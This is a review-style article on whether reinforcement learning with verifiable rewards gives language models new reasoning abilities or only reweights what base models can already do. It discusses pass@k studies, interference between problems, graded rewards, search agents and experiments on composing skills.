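Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with RLVR with their base models. For mathematics, the main base models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The SimpleRL project had already trained versions of these with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two other RLVR-trained models known for strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They tested the models on six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME.

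Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, drawing 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones. Worked examples usually help a base model, so leaving them out probably made the test harder for the base models.

The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem. But the base models improved faster with more attempts, and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Even the two trained models with strong AIME scores, which started nearly 30 points ahead, eventually fell behind their base models.

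The pattern was similar in programming and in math problems that include images, although the starting models there had already been through instruction tuning or distillation. The programming results matter because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained version solved one that the base model had not and failed to solve four that it had. Differences this small could be chance in any single comparison, but the result is convincing because it recurs across model families, benchmarks and types of task.

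The size of the loss depends on how long training lasts. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
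| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the trained model and the base model solve almost the same number of problems when given 256 attempts at each. After 450 steps, the trained model solves about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems than the base model does. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same result as the first 150 steps, with pass@256 on Omni-MATH between 67.0% and 69.7%. In this experiment, training didn't noticeably expand what the model could solve in 256 attempts, and longer training reduced it.

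### Lucky answers and likely solutions

With 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem, a base model will sometimes be right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, they found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25.

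The AIME check excluded problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model answered seven of these correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. One was ambiguous, and the base model produced a valid solution to five of the other six. The RL-trained model produced valid solutions to four out of six.

The check is useful but small, and solutions can be hard to judge by hand. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME answers as an example of correct reasoning. The problem states how many residents of a town own each of four things and asks how many own all four. The model adds the four totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and the model gets the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, so one could reasonably credit the model with knowing how to solve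 the problem, even though the solution as written is wrong.

They also asked whether the base model would have been likely to write the derivative's solutions. They measured this with perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token | everything before it) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean it gave the tokens lower probabilities on average. For two AIME problems, the researchers collected 16 responses from the base model, 16 from its derivative and eight from OpenAI's o1. Measured with the base model, the perplexities of the derivative's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the derivative's responses were typical of what the base model would write.

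This fits reweighting, but it covers only two problems, and an average over a long response can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4% but makes the base model a million times less likely to write the solution. The large samples of answers are much better evidence than the perplexities.

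### Why training loses solutions

In Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, the same decline appears in small Qwen and Llama models, where pass@256 averaged over four maths benchmarks fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. Their explanation starts from the fact that all problems share one set of weights. If training takes a small step of size η on response y to problem x, the log-probability of another response y′ to another problem x′ changes by about

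η · K · A

Here A is the advantage, meaning how much better y scored than the model's other attempts at x. K is the dot product of two gradients, which measures whether the weight change that makes y more likely also makes y′ more likely. When K is negative, reinforcing a good solution to one problem makes a good solution to another less likely. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference and found that it increased during training.

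When a model often solves a problem, many of its attempts are rewarded, so training can correct any interference from other problems. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts per training step, it finds a correct solution in only about 0.8% of steps. In all other steps, every attempt scores zero, so the advantages are zero and nothing counteracts the interference from easier problems. Training on those easier problems therefore makes correct solutions to the hard problem even less likely.

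If this is right, the loss comes from the choice of training problems and should be avoidable. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on problems it was unlikely to solve, with an added term to preserve what it could already do. Its pass@k at large k kept rising during training, but fell under ordinary GRPO. Adding a KL penalty alone doesn't have this effect. When Yue and colleagues tried a small one, it left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

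A later replication, in Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), adds little evidence. Verma trained Qwen3-14B, which already had a reasoning mode and so was not strictly a base model. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma calls the result decisive for that training set-up and cancelled a longer run because of it. But the test had only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 means the model solved 19 problems instead of 20. The same checkpoint's AIME score in reasoning mode had also dropped, from 45.8% to 22.2%, while a run that trained a low-rank adapter kept its score. The damage may therefore have come more from updating all the weights than from reinforcement learning itself.

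The decline can also begin early in training for agents, which use tools to complete tasks over many actions. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model's pass@8 on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks fell from 46.1% to 39.3% within 20 steps of reinforcement learning, a difference of six tasks in a single run. A second model, which had an extra stage of training before fine-tuning, stayed at 45% to 46%.

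### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overstates the ability of base models because it credits right answers that follow from bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to grade the chains of thought and checked some of its judgments by hand. On this metric, DAPO-32B scored higher than its base model at every K they tested, up to 1,024.

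They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, a the chance that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is then

μ = p·a + (1 − p)·b

and an attempt with valid reasoning beats the average by a − μ = (1 − p)(a − b). If a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the average is 0.27. Attempts with valid reasoning score 0.63 above it and the others 0.07 below it, so GRPO makes valid reasoning more common even though it never sees a grade for the reasoning.

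This is a good explanation of how RLVR can make a model's reasoning more reliable, but it doesn't imply that training creates new capabilities. In this account, training shifts probability from flawed solutions to valid ones, so if p is zero, there is no valid reasoning to reinforce.

The derivative's measured lead at K = 1,024 is the more serious challenge to Yue and colleagues, and it depends on the judge. If the base model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 100 of its attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 1% of flawed chains, the base model has a 63% chance of getting credit for the problem. Such mistakes favour whichever model has more lucky answers, presumably the base model, so they can't explain the derivative's lead. The opposite mistake could explain it, because a judge that was itself trained to write long, orderly reasoning might reject valid solutions that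 a base model has written untidily.

Scoring the reasoning also doesn't explain why the curves cross in programming, where luck matters much less. But Wen and colleagues point out that another team's trained models kept a lead on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, so the evidence from programming is mixed. On contest mathematics, Wen and colleagues make a good case that some of the base models' apparent coverage is luck.

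### Training for longer, or starting earlier

The ProRL paper, which presented a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning in 2025, takes a different view. According to Wen and colleagues, it argues that earlier experiments may have stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Verma writes that the recipe uses more training steps and a broad mix of tasks, and periodically resets the reference model.

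Resetting the KL penalty's reference to the trained model could matter because the next round then multiplies the weight of a correct response by exp(1/β) again. With β = 0.2, a success rate of one in a million rises to 0.015% after one round, 2.2% after two and 77% after three. Real runs may fall well short of these optimal values when successes are rare, but a series of resets can produce success rates that a single penalised run would not reach.

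ProRL goes further than this and reports new reasoning patterns after training. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL also acknowledges a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. More steps on mathematics alone don't seem to help, since pass@256 fell in both Yue's and Nguyen's runs. If prolonged training does expand what a model can solve, the variety of tasks and the resets are more likely causes than the number of steps. Verma's experiment doesn't test this, as Verma acknowledges.

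Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to each checkpoint saved along the way. At the checkpoint taken after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32. When they trained a checkpoint with SFT first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's distribution when applied directly, and that the narrowing others have found arises only after SFT.

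That conclusion is too broad. The maths models in Yue and colleagues' main comparison had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the base models still overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The two results can also be compatible. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and the base models in the earlier study often needed more than that to catch up, so a gain at 32 attempts may disappear at 256. For example, a checkpoint with a 2% success rate on every problem would solve about 48% of them within 32 attempts, but over 99% within 256.

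Even in the study most favourable to early reinforcement learning, the results depended heavily on pretraining. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining. A model four times as large scored higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning. A checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning predicted its score afterward fairly well.

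SFT didn't always narrow the model either. When Bansal and colleagues trained on all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem instead of just one, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning when the model had 8 or 32 attempts per problem. The varied solutions evidently taught the model approaches that it didn't learn from its own attempts during reinforcement learning.

### The base-model barrier

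Under the coverage principle, a theoretical account of what pretraining has to supply, a model must assign enough probability to good responses. Its average score may not show whether it does. Suppose two models both succeed on 10% of their attempts across a set of 100 problems. The first has a 10% chance on every problem, while the second has a 50% chance on 20 of them and a one in a billion chance on the rest. With 100 attempts per problem, the first would solve practically all 100 problems and the second would solve 20, so reinforcement learning would find successes to reward across the whole set with the first model but on only a fifth of it with the second.

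Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how much this matters in a simplified setting. A response has N tokens, each chosen from V options, and only one response is correct. Training adjusts a single linear layer on top of fixed features, which separate right tokens from wrong ones by a margin γ. If the base model gives the correct response a probability α, a basic reinforcement learning method can bring the error down to ε with roughly

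(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

checks of an answer, ignoring logarithmic factors. A success rate of 1% costs about 100/γ² checks for the first term, which is affordable.

The number of answers the learner must check depends on the problems where the base model does worst. To get the average error below 10%, for example, it depends on the 10th percentile of the base model's success probability across problems. If the model does no better than random guessing there, that probability is V^(−N) for an answer of N tokens with V options for each. With 20 tokens and 10 options for each, the learner may need around 10²⁰ checks. In the worst case, no algorithm that can only check complete answers avoids this.

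The learner can overcome this barrier if it can check each token as it goes. It then needs on the order of N·V checks (200 in the example), times a factor that depends on the margin. The base model only needs a fair chance of producing the right next token when all the previous tokens are right, instead of having to produce the whole solution. This is the mathematical version of Li and Liu's distinction between a rare behaviour and a barrier.

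These results describe the hardest cases the assumptions allow, so learning from outcome rewards can require exponentially many checks but doesn't always. They also assume fixed features, whereas in a real network, practice on solvable problems may improve the features needed for unsolved ones. Still, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. On MATH500, the post-trained version gave correct answers a higher probability than the base version did over most of the range, but for some problems, both had an estimated probability of zero.

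Clay and colleagues tested rewards for partial success in their experiment with the film quotation. Rewarding only exact copies had raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.5% to 10%. They then rewarded each attempt according to its edit distance from the quotation, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. With this reward, the success rate rose to nearly 50%. They conclude that the limits others attribute to reinforcement learning come from all-or-nothing rewards.

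The experiment shows that graded rewards make learning much easier. But as with the AIME problem, the original model could already succeed given enough attempts, so a better test would use a model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples. Computing the reward also required the answer, because the reward measured each output's distance from the quotation. For an unsolved research problem, someone would have to recognise progress without knowing the solution, which is often the hard part.

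### Agents that search

An agent gets new information between steps, even if nobody grades the steps. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that such interaction might let reinforcement learning go further than it does on single answers, and the results for agents look more favourable.

Researchers at Databricks describe one such agent in *KARL* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air, an already instruction-tuned model, to answer questions by searching large document collections. One version learned to write reports on biomedical questions, and each report was graded by how many of the expected facts it contained. The researchers measured max@k, the best grade among k attempts. After three rounds of training, the agent's grade on a single attempt matched the original model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the original model's best of sixteen.

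They take this to mean that the agent solves problems in two attempts that the original model can't solve in sixteen. The measure doesn't quite show that, because it is an average of partial grades, which could rise if reports included a few more facts on every question. Sixteen attempts is also few, since the base models in Yue's study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

The researchers trained a second version of the agent to find a person or thing that satisfies several conditions. Of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, this agent solved 37.2% at least once, though not every time. These questions weren't in the training data, so the agent hadn't memorised their answers.

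Some of the 37.2% is likely due to chance, so these questions may not all be newly solvable. If the original model had a 2.9% chance of solving each question on any one attempt, it would also have solved about 37% of them in another 16 attempts, without any training. The comparison needs that second run of the original model. It would probably show that training helped, since overall accuracy rose from about 44% to 57%.

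The researchers learned more about what training changed by swapping parts of the two agents. On long searches, the agent has to summarise its own history when it runs out of space. Accuracy was 54% when the original model searched and the trained model wrote the summaries, and 46% when the roles were reversed. Most of the gain therefore came from better summaries. The original model had also often used up its 200 steps without reaching an answer. A model that keeps the right notes and finishes in time can answer more questions within the same limits, even if it could already carry out every individual search.

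### Five gained and one lost

Zhai and colleagues gave their models 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where one search depended on the result of another, the starting model solved 77 at least once and the reinforcement-trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model never solved, and missed one that the starting model had solved. With a single attempt, the starting model was slightly better, at 36.3% to 33.5%, and the trained model overtook it only as the number of attempts grew. This is the reverse of the pattern in Yue and colleagues' curves, and Zhai and colleagues present it as a genuine expansion of capability.

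One can test whether five to one is more than chance. The 94 questions that both models solved or both failed carry no information about which is better. If the models are equally good, each of the other six is like a coin toss. The chance of five or six heads in six tosses is

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 0.11

and since a result of one to five would have been just as surprising, the two-sided p-value is 14/64, or about 0.22. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven more than a fifth of the time.

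The count was also five to one on questions that needed two independent searches. This undermines the claim that the expansion is specific to searches that build on each other, but it strengthens the case that training had an effect. Together the two sets give ten to two, with a p-value of about 0.04, although pooling them after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison with SFT is clearer. On the dependent searches, the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved one that the reinforcement-trained model missed (p-value about 0.02).

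All these tests evaluate particular trained models, so they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. A variant of the training that rewarded exploration gained four questions and lost three.

Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is also hard to reconcile with expansion in their sense, which requires the starting model to fail however many attempts it gets. They found that the trained model mostly issued searches to which the starting model assigned high probability, and that neither model benefited from more than two searches. They conclude that training reweights the starting model's existing strategies towards those that more often end in a correct answer. If so, the starting model would presumably have solved the five questions with enough attempts. The study may have found a more modest but still useful result, an expansion of the accessible support at 64 attempts.

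### What a claim of expansion needs

If a model fails a problem n times in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 4.6% for 64 failures, 0.29% for 1,024, and 0.03% for 10,000. A model that fails 64 times may therefore still solve the problem about once in 22 attempts.

For nearly all of these studies, the most useful next step would be to give the starting model many thousands of attempts at each problem that only the trained model solved. This takes much less compute than sampling a whole benchmark that heavily. If the trained model solves a problem 30% of the time and the starting model never does in 10,000 attempts, training has raised the success rate about a thousandfold or more. With an increase that large, it makes little practical difference whether the result is called a new capability or an extreme case of reweighting.

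For a fair comparison, researchers should also test the starting model with several prompts, including some with worked examples, and allow it the same tools and as many steps as the trained model had. They need to check the reasoning wherever a guess could succeed. The result should hold over several training runs, with fresh samples from both models, because problems chosen for a large difference between the models will tend to show a smaller one when retested.

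None of the studies here does all of this. Yue and colleagues come closest on the number of attempts, and their result is negative. Most of the positive results are based on 16, 32 or 64 attempts. The main exception is Wen and colleagues' study, which used 1,024.

### Larger models and new theorems

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, partly because reinforcement learning is expensive and partly because outsiders can't sample the base versions of leading commercial models. KARL, which started from a larger model, is an exception. Bansal and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model gained no more from reinforcement learning than their 1-billion-parameter one, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger with far longer and more varied training.

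In 2026, AI systems proved several famous open conjectures. The proofs were new, so the models can't have copied them from their training data. But the proofs don't by themselves show that reinforcement learning taught the models something new, because a new proof can combine steps that were already likely under the base model, and the systems had also been through pretraining and other stages of training. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, the same tools and a comparable amount of search, and count how often it succeeds. Proofs that a computer can check suit this experiment because a lucky guess can't pass.

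## Can fine-tuning combine old skills into new ones?

A new proof or program can consist entirely of familiar steps, which makes composition the hardest case to classify. A base model may reliably carry out each step when asked for it alone, yet never combine them in any practical number of attempts. If training then makes it solve the whole problem, this can be called reweighting because the model already had the component skills, or a new capability because it had not produced the full solution before. Several experiments since 2025 show that reinforcement learning can produce this result, but others with apparently similar set-ups did not find it.

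### How small changes add up

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model picks the right next step 30% of the time. It gets all ten right with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the chance at each step to 80%, the model solves the problem in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of attempts. Increasing the chance of each correct step less than threefold therefore makes the whole solution about 18,000 times as likely.

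The model can't learn to solve the ten-step problem by practising on it directly, because 16 attempts would include a success only about 0.009% of the time. But it can start with two-step problems, which it solves in 9% of attempts, so 16 attempts include a success 78% of the time. If this practice makes each step more reliable, the model will solve somewhat longer problems often enough to practise on those next.

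The formula for reweighting describes one prompt at a time, so it doesn't rule out combining old skills into new ones. Training on one problem also changes the model's output probabilities on others. Nguyen and colleagues attributed lost solutions to this effect, but combining skills requires the effect to be helpful.

The arithmetic assumes that a step practised in short problems also becomes more reliable in long ones, which may not be true. The model also has to recognise that a problem has several parts and use the result of each part in the next.

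### Nested string functions

The best-known experiment is in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing repeated neighbouring letters or deleting the vowels. They gave the functions meaningless names like func_16, so a model couldn't guess from the names what the functions did. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, in two stages.

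In the first stage, the model predicted the output of single functions, with each function's code in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorise what each function does. In the second stage, the model was trained on nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)) without the code, and was rewarded only if the final string was correct. This stage used only some of the functions, and the tests nested the others, which the model had learned individually but had not been trained to combine.

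Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two nested functions and near zero on three or more. When the training included two nested functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never been trained on more than two.

Rejection fine-tuning did much worse. In this method, the model attempts the same problems but trains only to imitate its own correct attempts. Repeated rounds on pairs of functions improved accuracy on three functions by less than one percentage point.

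Yuan and colleagues also compared the reinforcement-trained model with its starting point over many attempts. The gap shrank with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics, but widened on problems with three or more. With five nested functions, the trained model led by 4 percentage points at one attempt and by about 25 at 1,024. Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation, since the answer is a whole string. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found no new abilities because they trained and tested models on problems that base models could already solve.

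It is less clear what the model learned. Before reinforcement learning, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems and misread it in more than a third. In one example, it correctly explains func_7 but never gets to func_2. After training, it no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong. But the first stage may have caused the original problem, since training on 116,000 examples with one function each could easily have taught the model to apply one function and stop. Llama presumably saw plenty of nested code in pretraining, so reinforcement learning may partly have removed this habit. One could test this by telling the starting model to begin with the innermost function and work outwards.

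What the model learned from strings also helped with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A version of the model that had also learned the basics of Countdown in the first stage solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with no more Countdown training, raised this to 35%, while the same training on single string functions raised it only to 20%. A model that had learned to nest string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

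Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training and to build expressions with new structures. They learned to build expressions that divide evenly into smaller parts before they learned to build those that need one long chain of operations.

### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

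In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer on a rewriting game, because nobody knows everything in Llama's training data. The game has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one or more longer strings. If b can expand into dff, then dff can contract to b. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions. The model then had to contract a long word to the single letter it came from, writing out every step within 256 tokens.

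The difficulty levels depend on this limit. The ordinary step-by-step solution fits at level 1, exceeds the limit by one contraction at level 2, and exceeds it by one more at each further level. Reinforcement learning used levels 1 to 3 and rewarded any correctly formatted answer that ended in the right letter, even if some steps broke the rules. The researchers could check every step afterwards.

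With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of the 16 test problems at level 1, three at level 2 and one at level 3. It solved none of the 32 problems at levels 4 and 5 in nearly 33,000 total attempts, so its average success rate on them was below about 0.01%, with 95% confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

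The model did this by taking shortcuts. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then the model can replace bae with a in one step. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro contraction, and the pretraining text contained none. For about the first 5,000 training iterations, the model mostly became more reliable at steps it already knew. Macros then started to become common, and by about 12,500 iterations the model used them more than single contractions. Shortcuts that perform two independent contractions at once appeared later still. Towards the end of training, most macros the model used were ones it had found earlier.

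Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also tried many shortcuts, but far more of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how each method uses failures. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, compares attempts at the same problem, and whether it makes some feature of an answer more common depends on the sign of

(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

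Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an illegal shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy both successes in full, including the illegal step. With unlimited samples and tiny updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, so GRPO's advantage comes from how it learns from a few attempts at a time. This may also partly explain why imitation failed on nested strings.

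The pretrained model scored zero at levels 4 and 5 partly because the ordinary solution doesn't fit within the token limit. Testing the model with a longer limit would show how much this matters. Length probably wasn't the only obstacle, since the model also failed on six of the 16 problems whose solutions did fit.

The pretraining text also mattered. When it contained few contractions, the shortcuts never became established. Abdulsalam and colleagues then pretrained a model on text with as many contractions as one that had led to shortcuts, but with fewer of them in a row. This model hardly developed shortcuts either. The model therefore needed experience of making several contractions in succession, as well as knowledge of the individual ones.

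The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates. An XOR gate gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false. They replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens and used SFT to teach the model what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time. After SFT, the model simplified 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solution fitted within the 128-token limit, but rarely solved a harder one even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut.

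| Shortcut | Did training require it? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) = X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) = X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) = X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X = X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had not memorised particular strings. It also extended what it had learned to a closely related shortcut, but not to one with a different structure. This part of the study has the same weakness as the experiment with Llama, because Qwen3-4B probably already knew these identities under their usual names, and the SFT stage had just taught it to remove gates one by one. The rewriting game is better evidence that training built something new, because the pretraining text used there contained no shortcuts for the model to remember.

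### Both skills and still no progress

In Qu's experiments, most models that had both skills did not learn to combine them. The task uses five-digit strings and two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48201 gives 82014 and then 12014. Each problem takes two to four operations, including both F and G.

Qu varied what SFT taught three small models before reinforcement learning. Some learned F and G separately, and some of those then saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Others learned only F before they saw the same examples. The table gives the percentage of 150 test problems solved. The results after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

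| Taught before reinforcement learning | Model | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
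| F and G, then 300 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 53.3 | 86.8 | 97.1 |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 96.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 37.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 9.3 | 39.9 | 55.1 |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, the models in the first three rows all performed F and G almost perfectly when asked for one operation, but none solved any of the test problems. Only Gemma, which could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems, improved with training. If it solved each of those 6 just once in 64 attempts, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, so a slightly different run might have produced no correct answers to reward.

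With 100 combined examples, both Qwen models began to solve some problems, and reinforcement learning then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300 examples, Qwen3-1.7B could solve most problems before reinforcement learning, which mainly made it more consistent. So the same algorithm on the same task can look like expansion or reweighting, depending on what the model can already do.

Qu proposes predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from two measurements taken beforehand. The first is the share of problems the model solves within a sampling budget. The second is how reliably it performs the weakest step of a solution when given the correct intermediate state and the operation to apply. If both are high, training should amplify solutions the model can already produce. If only the second is high, the model has difficulty combining the steps, and if both are low, it lacks a skill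 the solution requires.

The table supports the first measurement better than the second. Models that learned only F before the 300 examples scored almost zero when asked for G alone, yet reinforcement learning raised them to between 17% and 40%. They had evidently learned to use G within a longer solution but couldn't use it on request. Qu acknowledges that the study doesn't show that measuring single steps improves the prediction. But models that knew both operations did benefit more from the same number of examples. After 100 examples, models that had learned only F solved nothing, before or after reinforcement learning.

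Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, report a similar failure. They used SFT to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 renamed numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains if SFT had included chains of two, but achieved nothing if SFT had included only separate problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning does not learn composition from scratch, and note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

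The two studies may be easier to reconcile than they seem. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on pairs, which their starting model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of at least three, skipping chains of two. Reinforcement learning on chains of two would show whether skipping them explains the difference in results.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, set a harder task. A model sees pairs of input and output grids and must write a program that turns one into the other, using a set of 119 building blocks. After SFT on one-step programs, reinforcement learning produced no two-step solutions. When SFT included two-step examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by 2.1 percentage points but made no difference at 256 or more attempts, and success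 on deeper programs did not change.

Here the model had to discover which of 119 building blocks to combine. There are up to 14,161 ordered pairs and 1.7 million triples, though many of them don't fit together. In the string task, by contrast, the prompt states which functions to apply and in what order. Learning to apply a given combination is a much smaller achievement than learning to find one, but studies of composition often use the same word for both.

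### Where the first successes come from

Models often fail to combine single skills in more ordinary tasks too. In *OMEGA (2025)*, models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills did well on each, but almost always failed when a problem needed two together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with operations on lists and trees. Training on single insertions and deletions hardly helped with sequences of them, while training on sequences helped with both.

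They explain this with a bound. If ε is the model's error rate on single steps, its chance of failing a problem with T steps is at most

C · ε

where C measures how poorly the single-step training covers the situations that come up in longer problems. At best, C equals T, so a 1% error rate guarantees at most 10% failures on ten-step problems. But suppose some situation makes up 5% of the steps in long problems and only 0.05% of the training. Then C is at least 10 × 0.05/0.0005 = 1,000, and the bound guarantees nothing. The nested strings show how this can happen. Llama learned each function on strings of 3 to 10 letters, but one of the functions appends a reversed copy of the string, so the next function may receive a longer input than any it has practised on.

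The model therefore needs some experience with combinations, but this needn't come from complete solutions written by a person or a stronger model. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had a small transformer solve the parts of a problem, joined its answers with a fixed rule, and trained it on the result. A model that could find its way through one room learned to cross grids of up to 13 connected rooms. The model had to solve the parts reliably. One that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on the larger grids, while one that started with 79.9% averaged 19.4%. They also found that when a model's own attempts rarely succeed, a short round of this training can give reinforcement learning its first successes.

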